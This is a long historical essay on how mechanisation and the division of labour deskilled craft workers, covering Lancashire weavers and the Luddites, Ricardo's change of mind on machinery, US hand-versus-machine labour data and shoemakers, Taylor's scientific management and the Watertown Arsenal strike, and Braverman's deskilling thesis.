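The wars with France and the slumps that followed them also reduced demand for the cloth. Cheap yarn had earlier created a shortage of weavers in Lancashire, but Cunningham adds that British spinners also exported yarn to German manufacturers, who had it woven in Germany, so there was little market on the Continent for English cloth.

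Acemoglu and Johnson, following Thompson, put more weight on power. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from acting together to raise wages, and few working men could vote. Thompson argues that fear of the French Revolution united landowners, who wanted to suppress political clubs, with manufacturers, who wanted to suppress unions, and that the Combination Acts served both. The weavers' attempts to get help from Parliament fit this account, but the ban on unions alone cannot explain their losses. Cunningham, following the historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb, describes the Acts as a dead letter to a considerable extent, despite occasional severe prosecutions. The London tailors were subject to the same Acts when their wages peaked in 1813, but they could organize through their houses of call, while the weavers were scattered over hundreds of villages.

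Handloom weavers' pay had already halved by 1820. It kept falling afterwards as power looms multiplied, and the new machines destroyed a trade that was already poor.

Allen argues that high pay helped to create the power loom. Edmund Cartwright patented a loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 trying to make it work. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful one in 1803, but it averaged only 35 picks a minute, barely half the speed of a good hand weaver. It could compete because factories worked longer hours, paid the women who ran it less than hand weavers earned, and used a new machine to dress the yarn with flour paste before weaving. The dressing machine reduced preparation so much that one woman with an assistant could run two looms.

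Allen calculated that, at the average prices of 1800–14, such a loom had to run at 36 to 38 picks to earn a normal return of 10 to 15 per cent in a mill with 100 looms. Horrocks's loom ran at very close to that speed. He also calculated that if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed 64 picks to earn the same return, a speed that looms did not reach until about 1820. On this argument, weavers' high wages made a crude machine worth using, and manufacturers then improved it by using it.

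The fit may be partly luck, because Allen models a medium-grade cloth and the earliest power looms wove coarse calico. But he also has evidence from Ulster, where the same looms, slightly modified, could have woven linen. Manufacturers there still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost a shilling a day. Famine and emigration then raised wages, and power looms spread in the 1850s. If Allen is right, the collapse of weavers' pay in Lancashire must also have protected the hand loom for a while, since power looms had to compete with people who would work for very little.

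### Petitions and strikes

The weavers sought legal remedies before they began breaking looms. The Arbitration Act of 1800 was meant to give them a cheap way to settle disputes with employers, but neither it nor an 1804 amendment worked. In 1808 they campaigned for a legal minimum wage. Cunningham quotes a witness who said that the smaller manufacturers of Blackburn had also petitioned for one, presumably to protect themselves from rivals who paid less. Parliament refused, and weavers went on strike that year.

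In 1813, according to Cunningham, 10,000 weavers joined a strike and the authorities sent strikers to gaol. The authorities let Glasgow's weavers combine to obtain an official decision on wage rates, then arrested their leaders for organising a strike to enforce it. By then Parliament had given up on regulating wages. Another strike followed in 1818. In August 1819 troops broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were calling for parliamentary reform, a cause many handloom weavers supported. The deaths there became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

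### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1817 groups of workers in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire broke machines in the name of "Ned Ludd", supposedly an apprentice who had attacked a stocking frame with a hammer after being told off. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* argues that most machine-breakers objected to how employers used machines and what this did to their work, although "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes new technology. Workers sometimes also broke machines to put pressure on an employer, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". The three main trades involved had different grievances.

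The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire made stockings on a machine that William Lee had invented over two centuries earlier, in the reign of Elizabeth I. According to a familiar story, the queen discouraged Lee because his frame would impoverish her subjects. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017) traces the story to the memories of old knitters, which Gravenor Henson recorded in 1831, and finds no documents to support it.

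The knitters' complaint was against certain hosiers, not a new machine. These hosiers paid low rates, hired people without a proper apprenticeship, and used wide frames for "cut-ups", stockings cut from a sheet of knitted fabric and sewn together instead of knitted to shape. Cut-ups were cheap and fell apart, which damaged the trade's reputation. Richard Conniff, quoted in The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011), writes that the knitters attacked only manufacturers who used machines in a "fraudulent" way. Their situation closely resembled the tailors', since in both trades an employer could undercut skilled men with ordinary tools and cheaper workers.

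Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, counts at least 100 attacks in the first Midland outbreak, which destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames. The knitters temporarily won higher wages and a halt to cut-ups.

The croppers of Yorkshire had the clearest grievance against machinery. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears, which took strength and long practice. Gig mills raised the surface mechanically, and shearing frames did the cutting. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* reports that the croppers particularly resented the spread of these machines. Parliament had repealed the last of the old laws protecting woollen workers in 1809, and the attacks began early in 1812. In April, defenders of Rawfolds Mill near Huddersfield shot several attackers dead. Christopher Klein recounts that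 Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, weeks later.

The croppers briefly stopped the use of shearing frames in 1812. Wool workers in the West Country, who had fought the gig mill between 1799 and 1802, kept it out until after 1815. Horn counts this as the only fairly clear success of English industrial machine-breakers outside the city of Leicester, but the West Country was already losing the woollen trade to Yorkshire.

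The cotton weavers of Lancashire joined the Luddite attacks in April 1812. A crowd attacked Daniel Burton's steam-loom factory at Middleton, where five people died and eighteen were wounded before a group of colliers returned to complete the attack. There were then too few power looms in the country to have caused the weavers' poverty, but the weavers were right to expect that the looms would harm them later.

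Handloom weavers attacked power looms on a larger scale in April 1826, during a severe depression. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes four days of rioting in east Lancashire, where about 60,000 of the 150,000 inhabitants were handloom weavers. Their weekly earnings had fallen from as much as 23 shillings at the start of the century to between 5 and 8. The rioters set out to destroy every power loom in the district without damaging other property or hurting anyone. Horn puts the total for Lancashire that year at 21 factories attacked and 1,000 looms destroyed.

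The government responded in 1812 by sending 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. A new law that February made frame-breaking punishable by death. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 and sent dozens more to Australia. Smaller outbreaks continued in the Midlands until early 1817.

Historians disagree about whether this resistance slowed mechanisation. Landes and Joel Mokyr think it made no real difference, while Horn describes a consensus that machine-breakers had limited, mostly temporary successes. The loom counts suggest little lasting effect in cotton. The number of power looms rose almost sixfold between 1813 and 1820, and sevenfold between 1820 and 1833 despite the 1826 riots.

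The closest quantitative evidence comes from farm labourers, who destroyed threshing machines across southern England in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2017) found that parishes with more threshing machines had more riots. To check that the machines caused the unrest, they used soil type, which affected whether farmers bought the machines but presumably not how rebellious the labourers were. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs. They also reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. The abstract of the 2020 published version keeps the finding about the causes of the riots but omits the slowdown, so the evidence for the slowdown is weaker.

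### Ricardo changes his mind

During the weavers' troubles, David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, changed his mind about whether machinery could harm workers. His *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1817, did not warn that it might. In May 1817 he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. In 1819, newly elected to Parliament, he told the Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor".

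The recent history of cotton seemed to support David Ricardo's early view that machinery benefited workers. Spinning machines had displaced thousands of people, and many of them had found work in weaving. But in the third edition of his *Principles* (1821), he added a chapter called "On Machinery" and admitted that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". He now thought that workers could be right to fear machines.

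His new argument rested on the example of an employer who has £13,000 a year to spend on his workers' food and other necessities. The workers produce £15,000 worth, of which he keeps £2,000 as profit and uses the rest to employ them again. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so they produce a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He still takes his £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 to employ people the next year instead of £13,000. An employer could therefore gain from a machine that made his workers worse off, at least until higher profits led to enough saving to hire them again.

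Acemoglu and Johnson think events probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height. He already knew Barton's argument, so it is unlikely to have persuaded him on its own. They admit that nobody has identified a moment when he changed his mind, and Ricardo's example is about food and necessities, not looms. Mokyr reads Ricardo's chapter as still optimistic about the long run.

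Wages across the economy, adjusted for prices, were roughly flat until the 1820s on the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, though another index gives a more favorable result. Displaced spinners had been able to move into weaving, but displaced weavers had no similar trade to enter. Acemoglu and Johnson draw a warning about AI from this, but Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery, because he expected that capital would otherwise move abroad and take the jobs with it.

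## Hand shops and factories in the United States, 1850–1910

The evidence on London's tailors and Lancashire's weavers is mostly about pay, which is an uncertain guide to skill. The United States has a better record. In 1894 Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to report on how machinery had changed the productive power of labour. His Hand and Machine Labor study, published in 1899 in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages, lists each step in making several hundred products by old and new methods, and who did it. *De-skilling*, by Atack, Margo and Rhode, uses a digitised copy to measure how much work had passed to less skilled people and how far powered machines were responsible.

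### The same shoe made twice

For each product, Wright's agents first visited two factories with up-to-date machinery and took the details from the books and payrolls, with help from a manager or foreman. They then looked for two accounts of how people had made the same thing by hand. Wright's staff published the fuller account of each method.

Each product was narrowly defined, and number 71, for example, was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes with welts, single soles and soft box toes. For each method, the tables list the operations in order, with the worker's job title and the time taken. The staff matched a hand operation to a factory operation if the half-made shoe was at the same stage before and after each, whatever tools the worker used. A single shoemaker made the hand version, and his fifth operation, cutting out the sock linings, matched the factory's sixth. Sometimes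 the factory had split one hand operation into several, and the staff matched the hand operation to the whole group.

Atack and colleagues analysed 4,398 of these matches, from 550 products. They left out operations that existed only in the hand shop or only in the factory.

### Who did the work

The tables contain 1,703 different job titles. Atack and colleagues sorted them into four groups, using a scheme that the census official Alba Edwards developed in the 1910s. Skilled blue-collar workers needed long training or an apprenticeship, along with judgment and dexterity. Semi-skilled operatives needed little or no training and only moderate judgment. Common labourers provided physical strength, and white-collar workers managed or did the bookkeeping. The table gives each group's average percentage share of the time spent on an operation.

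| | Skilled blue-collar | Operatives | Labourers | White-collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 43.1 | 50.5 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| In the factory | 12.4 | 83.3 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Factory, with powered machines | 8.3 | 89.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Factory, without powered machines | 17.5 | 75.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |

In 36 per cent of the matched operations, operatives and labourers did more of the work in the factory than in the hand shop. The switch was nearly always complete, with a skilled worker doing the whole operation in the hand shop and an operative doing all of it in the factory. Operatives and labourers already did more than half of the hand work, which limited how many operations could shift towards them. Factories shifted about three-quarters of the operations that had involved skilled workers towards less skilled people.

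The third and fourth rows show that powered machines cannot fully explain why skilled workers lost operations. About 45 per cent of factory operations used no steam, water or electric power, and skilled workers lost most of those operations too. On average, factories needed only 17 per cent of the time that hand shops took for the same operation, and in earlier work Atack and colleagues attributed just a quarter to a third of that speed advantage to power.

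### Powered machines or smaller jobs

A simple comparison of powered and unpowered operations may not show how much deskilling the machines caused. Owners chose which operations to power, presumably the most profitable ones to power, and those operations may have differed in other ways. Atack and colleagues therefore predicted the use of powered machines from something owners had not chosen, the verb that described the task in the hand shop.

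A member of the team who knew the history of technology was given only a list of the verbs and sorted them by whether such work could have been mechanised anywhere in the world by the end of the century. This person classed cutting, sewing, stitching, smoothing and conveying as feasible to mechanise, and making, putting, overseeing, finishing and marking as not feasible. Factories were about 30 percentage points more likely to use power where the verb was classed as feasible, so the verbs could serve as an instrumental variable, a stand-in for the owner's decision to use power.

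On this estimate, using power raised the chance that an operation passed to less skilled workers by 10.1 percentage points. Since 55.3 per cent of factory operations used power, it accounts for about 5.6 of the 35.7 points of deskilling (0.553 × 10.1), or 16 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 27 per cent.

The method assumes that the verb describing a job affected who did it only through the use of machines. This is doubtful, because cutting and stitching are repetitive and an owner could give them to a lower-paid worker with or without steam. Overseeing, by contrast, requires judgment under any system. If this mattered much, the true share due to machines is lower than 16 per cent.

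Division of labour explains much more of the deskilling than powered machines do. The average worker performed 49 per cent of the operations on a product in hand shops and 9 per cent in factories. Atack and colleagues found that this difference accounted for about 45 per cent of the deskilling, while the share for powered machines dropped to 8 per cent in the same calculation. Larger production runs, typically about fifteen times the size of those in hand shops, accounted for another 17 per cent. Dividing work in this way, as the Babbage principle describes, depended more on a large market than on powered machinery. American employers were dividing work more finely well before steam power spread widely after the Civil War, and the railways then gave them more customers.

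There are two reasons to treat the 45 per cent with caution. Atack and colleagues do not claim it is causal, because they had no equivalent of the verbs for the division of labour. Part of the link also results from their coding, which classed anyone who made the whole product alone as skilled. A one-man shop therefore counts as both undivided and skilled by definition.

Mechanisation and the division of labour are also hard to separate in principle. The 16 per cent covers only a machine's direct effect on the operation where it was used. But a machine that does one task very fast gives an owner reason to reorganise the rest of the work around it, and Atack and colleagues argue that machines made single tasks cheaper to learn, which made it profitable to split the work further. Machines may therefore have caused some of what they attribute to the division of labour. Even so, their result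 rules out the simple account in which steam engines took over the craftsman's skill.

### Weak points in the record

For about a quarter of the products, the agents found hand producers still at work in rural areas. For the rest, they relied on information from employers or workmen who had once made the article by hand, in one case about methods of 1813. These informants probably remembered whether a worker was a shoemaker or an operative, but they could easily have misremembered how long the work took.

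Wright also told his agents to seek out the most advanced factories and the most primitive hand methods. Atack and colleagues think the data therefore probably overstate deskilling in manufacturing as a whole. Nobody can check which establishments the agents chose, because Congress later ordered the forms listing their names and addresses destroyed.

Job title is the measure of skill, so an operative with ten years on a difficult machine counts the same as one who started last week. The matching also leaves out any new operation that appeared only in the factory, and because the tables cover production, they largely omit the people who kept the accounts. The tables are very good evidence of what factories took from the craftsman's job, but poor evidence of what factories added elsewhere.

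### The shrinking middle

The census fills part of that gap. Katz and Margo found that the skilled share of manufacturing work fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910. The share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7 points, so the white-collar share rose by about 10. They call this loss of the middle "hollowing out" and attribute the white-collar growth to larger establishments. In a small shop the master did the managing himself, but a large establishment selling to distant markets needed managers and clerks.

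Establishment size was also linked to the use of low-skilled labor. Katz and Margo used samples from the manufacturing censuses of 1850 to 1880 and took the share of women and children in the workforce as a sign of low-skilled work, a rough measure with the same weakness as Babbage's wages for pin-makers. Steam-powered establishments employed a larger share of women and children, but only because they were bigger. Among establishments of the same size, those with steam employed a smaller share. This agrees with the results from the Hand and Machine Labor study, although the data are quite different.

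Few artisans could move from the shrinking craft trades into the growing number of white-collar jobs. Many of those jobs required secondary schooling, and their pay rose somewhat faster than other pay between 1820 and 1880, which suggests that employers had trouble filling them. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024), in *Occupational Switching During the Second Industrial Revolution*, followed individual manufacturing workers from one census to the next. Between 1860 and 1880, about 11 per cent of craftsmen in their twenties had white-collar jobs ten years later, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 45 to 69. The younger men also moved down more often, with 16 per cent becoming operatives, compared with 7 per cent of the older men. Two-thirds of the older men were still craftsmen.

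Farming had been another way out for craftsmen. Half of those who changed occupation after 1860 were farming ten years later. By 1940 fewer than a tenth of those who switched went into farming, and a larger share becoming operatives and labourers made up most of the difference.

### What happened to the shoemakers

Historians have followed individual workers most closely in the shoe trade. In 1860 the United States had over 130,000 shoemakers, spread over most of its counties. Sewing machines had already speeded up the stitching of uppers, but attaching the sole still took hours of skilled work. Lyman Blake invented a machine to sew on soles in 1858 and sold the patent to a businessman, Gordon McKay. With the machine, which became known as the McKay stitcher, a less skilled worker could sew soles sixty times faster than a shoemaker could by hand. By 1871 it was producing 40 per cent of American-made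 shoes. In Massachusetts the number of pairs made rose by 93 per cent between 1860 and 1870, while employment in the trade fell by a quarter.

McKay leased his machines for a royalty on every pair of shoes, and in 1870 firms in only 15 counties had them. Factory shoes therefore reached some towns cheaply by rail and others at much greater cost. *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States* (Cockriel 2024) measures the damage to shoemakers by comparing them with other craftsmen in the same places, and then comparing places that McKay shoes reached easily with places that they did not.

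By 1870 about 54 per cent of shoemakers in the least exposed counties had left the trade, compared with almost 70 per cent in the most exposed. Changing jobs was common, and about half of other craftsmen also switched occupation in that decade, though some of those switches must be errors in linking one census to the next. The shoemakers who left did not do well. In the counties that had the machine, 19 per cent were working in shoe factories by 1870, for less than they had earned at the bench. Very few moved away. Among those who reported any property, men in the most exposed counties had about 15 per cent less than they would otherwise have had, a loss Cockriel estimates at 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

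Shoemakers in Massachusetts were leaving the trade before the McKay stitcher existed, because employers had already divided the work and brought in sewing machines for the uppers. Without Massachusetts, the estimated effect on leaving the trade falls by about a third, while the effect on property stays the same.

Shoemakers' sons lost as well. Of the shoemakers' children recorded in 1850, 29 per cent of those with an occupation were shoemakers ten years later. In the next decade the figure was 15 per cent or lower. They did not move into other skilled trades instead. Sons from the most exposed counties were less likely to be managers in 1880 and 1900 or full-time students in 1880, and their occupations paid up to 7.6 per cent less. The new industry had some better jobs, but Cockriel counts fewer than a hundred machinists in the shoe firms and McKay's repair business together in 1870, when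 employment in shoemaking had dropped by some 35,000. The number of managers and foremen rose from 2,700 to 4,300 over the decade.

Other families gained, because poor men's sons who could never have spent years learning to make shoes could get factory jobs. Before the machine, recruits to the trade came from homes with about 40 per cent more property than the median. By 1870 their fathers had a third less than the median, and by 1880 half as much. Cockriel estimates that shoemakers and their children lost about $65 million in all, compared with savings of about $95 million in the cost of making shoes. Both estimates depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that the losses were of the same order of magnitude as the gains in efficiency.

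English bootmaking went through much the same change with less harm to the men already in it. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) used the occupations that people wrote on census forms between 1851 and 1911 to separate the tasks within the trade. About 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Yet the total number of bootmakers hardly changed, from about 220,000 in 1851 to 213,000 in 1911, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. The old jobs declined in every county, while nearly half of the new ones were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so a village bootmaker's son might have to leave home to get one.

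Vipond followed individuals across censuses and found that established bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their places. The trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. This is compositional deskilling with little skill loss in any one person, since established workers kept their craft but had few people to teach it to. A survey of working bootmakers at almost any date would therefore have understated the change.

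Vipond's explanation is that when employers adopt machines slowly, some demand for the old skill survives and existing workers fill it, so newcomers have to look elsewhere. The American case fits this, since the McKay stitcher took two-fifths of the market in ten years and established shoemakers left the trade in large numbers. The comparison is loose, however, because Cockriel measures the extra losses in places more open to competition, while Vipond asks how many bootmakers were displaced in total. Staying in the trade also did not always mean keeping the same work, since the American census still counted men as shoemakers when they only repaired factory-made shoes.

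## Scientific management and the deskilling debate, 1900–1990

Nineteenth-century factory owners split up craft jobs one operation at a time, wherever they saw a saving, and few wrote down a general method. In metalworking, much of the skill survived into the twentieth century, and managers still relied on knowledge that only their workers had. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted managers to take over that knowledge systematically. He called his system scientific management, but most people called it Taylorism. Its critics later made it the centre of a theory of deskilling.

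### Taylor's method

In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor described a works with 500 to 1,000 men in twenty or thirty trades. The men had learned by word of mouth and by watching each other, so there might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing each small part of the work. The foremen had usually been first-class workmen, but they knew far less than the men under them combined. A manager could only offer better pay or promotion and hope that the men would use their knowledge on his behalf. Taylor claimed that in nineteen works out of twenty they instead worked as slowly as they dared while trying to look busy. The window-glass blowers' employers probably saw the blowers' limit on output in much the same way.

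Taylor's remedy had three main steps. Managers would first collect the workers' traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules, tables and formulae. Next they would move planning from the shop floor to an office, because nobody could work at a machine and a desk at once, and because he thought planning and doing usually needed different types of men. Finally, the office would give the work back to each man as a task. Written instructions, prepared at least a day ahead, would specify what to do, how to do it and the exact time allowed. A man who finished correctly within the time would earn 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wage.

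Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where each labourer in a gang of about 75 loaded about 12½ tons of pig iron a day. Taylor's team decided that a first-class man should load 47. They studied the gang for several days and picked one man to start with, whom Taylor calls Schmidt. Schmidt agreed to lift, walk and rest exactly when told, for $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. On these figures his pay rose by 61 per cent and his output by 276 per cent, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4. Historians who later checked the company's records concluded that Taylor had embellished the story.

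Even in Taylor's account, Schmidt lost autonomy but no skill, because carrying iron required no apprenticeship. In the skilled trades, however, Taylor's method began by collecting the workers' knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the man best suited to a job was almost always incapable of understanding the science behind it. His better argument was that workers did the same task in fifty or a hundred ways, and a manager who compared them may well find one better than any single worker knew. But once the office held the full record, the employer no longer had to bargain with his workers for their knowledge.

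### The strike at Watertown Arsenal

The army's arsenal at Watertown, near Boston, employed about 400 men, mainly on gun carriages for coastal defence. They earned a day wage, worked eight-hour days and had generous leave. General William Crozier, who ran the army's weapons production and admired Taylor's system, did not expect men with such good jobs to strike. The arsenal spent two years training managers, rearranging the shops and buying new tools before Taylor's time-study specialist, Dwight Merrick, arrived to time the work with a stopwatch.

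Westlander (2020), in *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* ("The first strike and its consequences"), describes what happened next, drawing partly on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor. The machinists let Merrick time them without protest. The trouble began in August 1911, when he started timing the moulders, who made the moulds for metal castings in the foundry. The first was Hendry, who had twenty years' experience. Merrick calculated that Hendry would have to finish a piece every 24 minutes to earn a bonus of a third of his day's pay, and that at 40 minutes he would earn only his day wage. Hendry objected that even 40 minutes was too little. A manager offered 50, the time Hendry had been taking before. Another moulder had secretly timed the same job at 44 minutes.

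Twenty-four moulders signed a letter that called the stopwatch humiliating and "un-American in principle". The next day an experienced moulder refused to let Merrick time him, the managers dismissed him, and the others walked out with him. They had not told their union in Boston beforehand, and they returned to work within a week. During the strike they complained about being watched by someone who did not know their trade, and about times that ignored the dangerous moments when a moulder had to slow down.

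The strike mattered because the employer was the federal government. The moulders' union reported it to members of Congress, and the House of Representatives appointed a committee under William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official. Taylor spent more than a day reading the committee a prepared statement. When Wilson asked how workers could protect themselves against an unfair rate, Taylor answered that they could refuse to work at it, and that under his system workmen and managers were "the best of friends". Wilson pointed out that the managers had the power. When asked how he worked out the time to allow for delays, Taylor said he did so "through a very careful study".

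In March 1915 Congress passed an annual army funding act with a clause that barred using the act's money to pay supervisors while they timed the government employees under them with a stopwatch. The clause also barred using the money for bonuses, except for useful suggestions (U.S. Congress, 1915).

The moulders set out to block the new method outright and succeeded, but they gained no new say over methods or pay, and their success did not affect private employers. Taylor had avoided firms with unions, and only months before the moulders' strike he had boasted that his system had not caused a strike in thirty years. Many employers used his time studies without adopting the rest of his system. According to *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on Taylorism after 1915, this helped make the system so unpopular with unions. The moulders had not lost any skill when they walked out. They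 were defending their autonomy and pay, and perhaps guarding against how the office might use its record of their work.

### From Ure to Braverman

Employers had wanted to depend less on skilled men long before Taylor. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the cotton mills, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that factories took processes away from the "cunning workman" and gave them to machines that a child could supervise. He expected owners to replace trained artisans with ordinary labourers, and men with women and children, and he approved. One of his prize examples was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated much of a skilled spinner's work. By his account, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts's Manchester firm for it during a strike.

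Karl Marx quoted Ure at length in *Capital* (1867) and condemned what Ure had praised. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, describe two stages in Marx's account. In early workshops, employers relied on skills that only the workers had, which made the workers hard to replace. Later, machines incorporated those skills, and most workers became interchangeable attendants.

In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the Harvard economist Stephen Marglin argued that control over workers mattered even before machines were introduced. Adam Smith's gains from dividing up pin-making did not require anyone to do one operation for life, since a worker could draw wire for a day or two, then straighten it, and lose little time changing tasks. In Marglin's view, merchants divided the work because a worker who made only part of a product needed a merchant to combine the parts, which secured the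 merchant's role and profit. He also argued that factories first succeeded because owners could supervise workers and set their hours, and that better technology came later.

The Lancashire employers who gathered hand weavers into supervised workshops fit Marglin's account well. The power loom fits it less well, because it spread as it became cheaper to run than a hand loom. David Landes argued against Marglin that factories prevailed because they cost less. Marglin's criticism of Smith also does not refute Babbage's reason for dividing work, which is that employers can pay less for the easier operations. That saving would appeal even to an employer who had no interest in control.

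Harry Braverman had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before he became a publisher. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) combined ideas from Marx, Babbage and Taylor into a general theory of work in the twentieth century.

1. An employer buys a worker's time and capacity to work, not a fixed amount of work.
2. The worker has little interest in producing as much as the employer wants, so the employer needs control over how the work is done.
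3. Craft skill gets in the way, because a worker who knows more than the manager can decide the method and pace. It is also expensive, for Babbage's reason.
4. Employers therefore separate planning from doing. They gather the knowledge of the trade in the management's hands and use it to direct each step.
5. They choose machinery partly for the same purpose, so new technology tends to increase their control even when it could have been used differently.
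6. Competition for profit pushes employers everywhere in this direction, in offices as well as workshops.

Braverman concluded that work would polarise into a few jobs in which a person's time is extremely valuable and many in which it is worth almost nothing.

Some of the best evidence for the fourth step comes from Taylor's earlier book *Shop Management*, where he wrote that his system would not reach its full potential until almost all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would cost less than the men employed before. Braverman added that separating planning from doing creates a second version of production on paper, and with it many new jobs "not in the flow of things but in the flow of paper", a phrase quoted in The Next Layer's review of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Employers then divided and timed the paperwork too. Braverman reproduced a table of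 standard times for clerks that allowed 0.009 of a minute, or about half a second, for turning in a swivel chair.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since Taylor himself described the problem in much the same way. Most of the debate has been about the fourth and sixth steps, and whether taking skill away is the only good way, or even the usual way, for an employer to get what he wants.

### Objections and replies

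The obvious difficulty for Braverman was that skilled jobs were multiplying. In 1960 Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and their co-authors had argued in *Industrialism and Industrial Man* that new technology required rising levels of skill and responsibility. Braverman agreed that the average had risen and called this a tautology, because production now used more science than before. What mattered to him was who had the knowledge. If engineers gain more than machine operators lose, the average goes up, but the operators are no better off. So his claim was partly about job deskilling among manual and clerical workers and partly about the mix of jobs, and a rising average does not refute either. (He hardly used the word "deskilling" himself, and wrote about the destruction of craftsmanship.)

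In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, John Bellamy Foster describes deskilling as a general tendency that other forces may modify. This makes the theory harder to test, because almost any set of figures is compatible with such a tendency unless somebody specifies how strong it is. Foster cites research by Erik Olin Wright and Joachim Singelmann, which found that American jobs with little control over the work expanded during the 1960s while those with a lot of autonomy declined. Wright's later work with Bill Martin found the opposite for the 1970s.

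If capitalists divided work to control their workers, the Soviet Union should have organised it differently, because it had no capitalists. But Lenin urged Soviet industry to study Taylor, and Braverman admitted that Soviet factories differed from capitalist ones only in details. Kerr and his colleagues thought that any industrial society would divide people into managers and managed. Braverman replied that the Soviet Union had copied Western methods because it was desperate to raise production quickly. He may be right, but his explanation also suggests that the methods raised production. The copying also makes it impossible to tell how an industrial economy would have organised work without a Western model to copy.

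Critics also complained that the workers in Braverman's book do very little. He had deliberately left out unions and politics, and Foster defends this as a limit that any careful author might set. But the omission affects the conclusion, because what workers do changes how far employers can go. The men who minded the self-acting mule, which Ure had expected to tame the spinners, formed strong unions and kept their well-paid position, with assistants under them, into the twentieth century. At Watertown, 24 moulders and a sympathetic committee chairman put an end to stopwatch timing.

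Some later writers whom Qin and Cheon discuss kept Braverman's view of the conflict but dropped the idea that employers have only one way of dealing with it. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which means close supervision and little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", which gives workers some freedom so that they will use their initiative for the firm. Richard Edwards described how personal bullying by foremen gave way in larger firms to control by the pace of machinery, and later to control by rules, grades and career ladders. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where the men made a competitive game of beating their piece-rate quotas. They enjoyed it, and their employer got more work out of them without having to force them.

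Responsible autonomy is the most serious challenge to the fourth step, since it gives employers a reason to leave skill with workers. A manager who cannot foresee every problem needs workers who can deal with problems as they arise. Braverman had seen schemes for giving workers more say and thought them mostly a pretence, because workers chose only between options that management had already fixed. This was often true, but a firm that lets a machinist plan his own cuts has given him real control over his work.

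Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that in his introduction Braverman answered the charge that he idealised the craftsman. He wrote that his nostalgia was "for an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would combine mastery of their work with modern science. His example was again pin-making, where a single machine now turned coils of wire into millions of pins a day, already packed in paper. The old reasons for keeping a worker at one operation had gone, and a group of workers could have learned to run, repair and improve the whole machine between them.

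Braverman did not want to bring the old crafts back, but he is still open to the charge that he overrated them. Most London journeymen tailors could only sew, their clubs kept women out, and American shoe factories gave jobs to boys too poor to learn the craft. If workers' skills were lower and more unequal to begin with than he assumed, his account exaggerates the average worker's loss, though it may still be accurate for a trained shoemaker.

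### Machinists and numerical control

Machine tools offered a good test of the fifth step because engineers developed two ways of automating the same work, one of which relied on the skilled worker. A machinist at a lathe or milling machine studied the drawing, decided the order of the cuts and the speed of the tool, and guided it by hand. In the late 1940s General Electric and others built "record-playback" machines, which recorded their own movements on tape while a machinist made the first part, then played back the tape to make the rest. Under numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with Air Force money from 1949, a programmer converted the drawing into numerical instructions, so the tape could be prepared in an office without a machinist ever having made the part.

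The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that companies passed over record-playback largely because it left control with the machinist. He quoted an engineer who had known both systems at General Electric and who said that numerical control gave management the control over speed, number of cuts and output that record-playback left to the worker. The Air Force then created a market for numerically controlled machines by buying them for its contractors.

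There was also a technical reason to prefer numerical control. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, which even an excellent machinist could hardly cut by hand, and a recording could be no better than the machinist's own work. Noble answered that most metal-cutting did not involve such parts, and that small workshops could have used a cheaper system that built on the skills they had. The military's needs therefore explain why numerical control was invented and funded, but not fully why so little effort went into the alternative for ordinary work. Noble's evidence about managers' attitudes is somewhat persuasive on that point, but he could not show how well record-playback would have done with the same funding.

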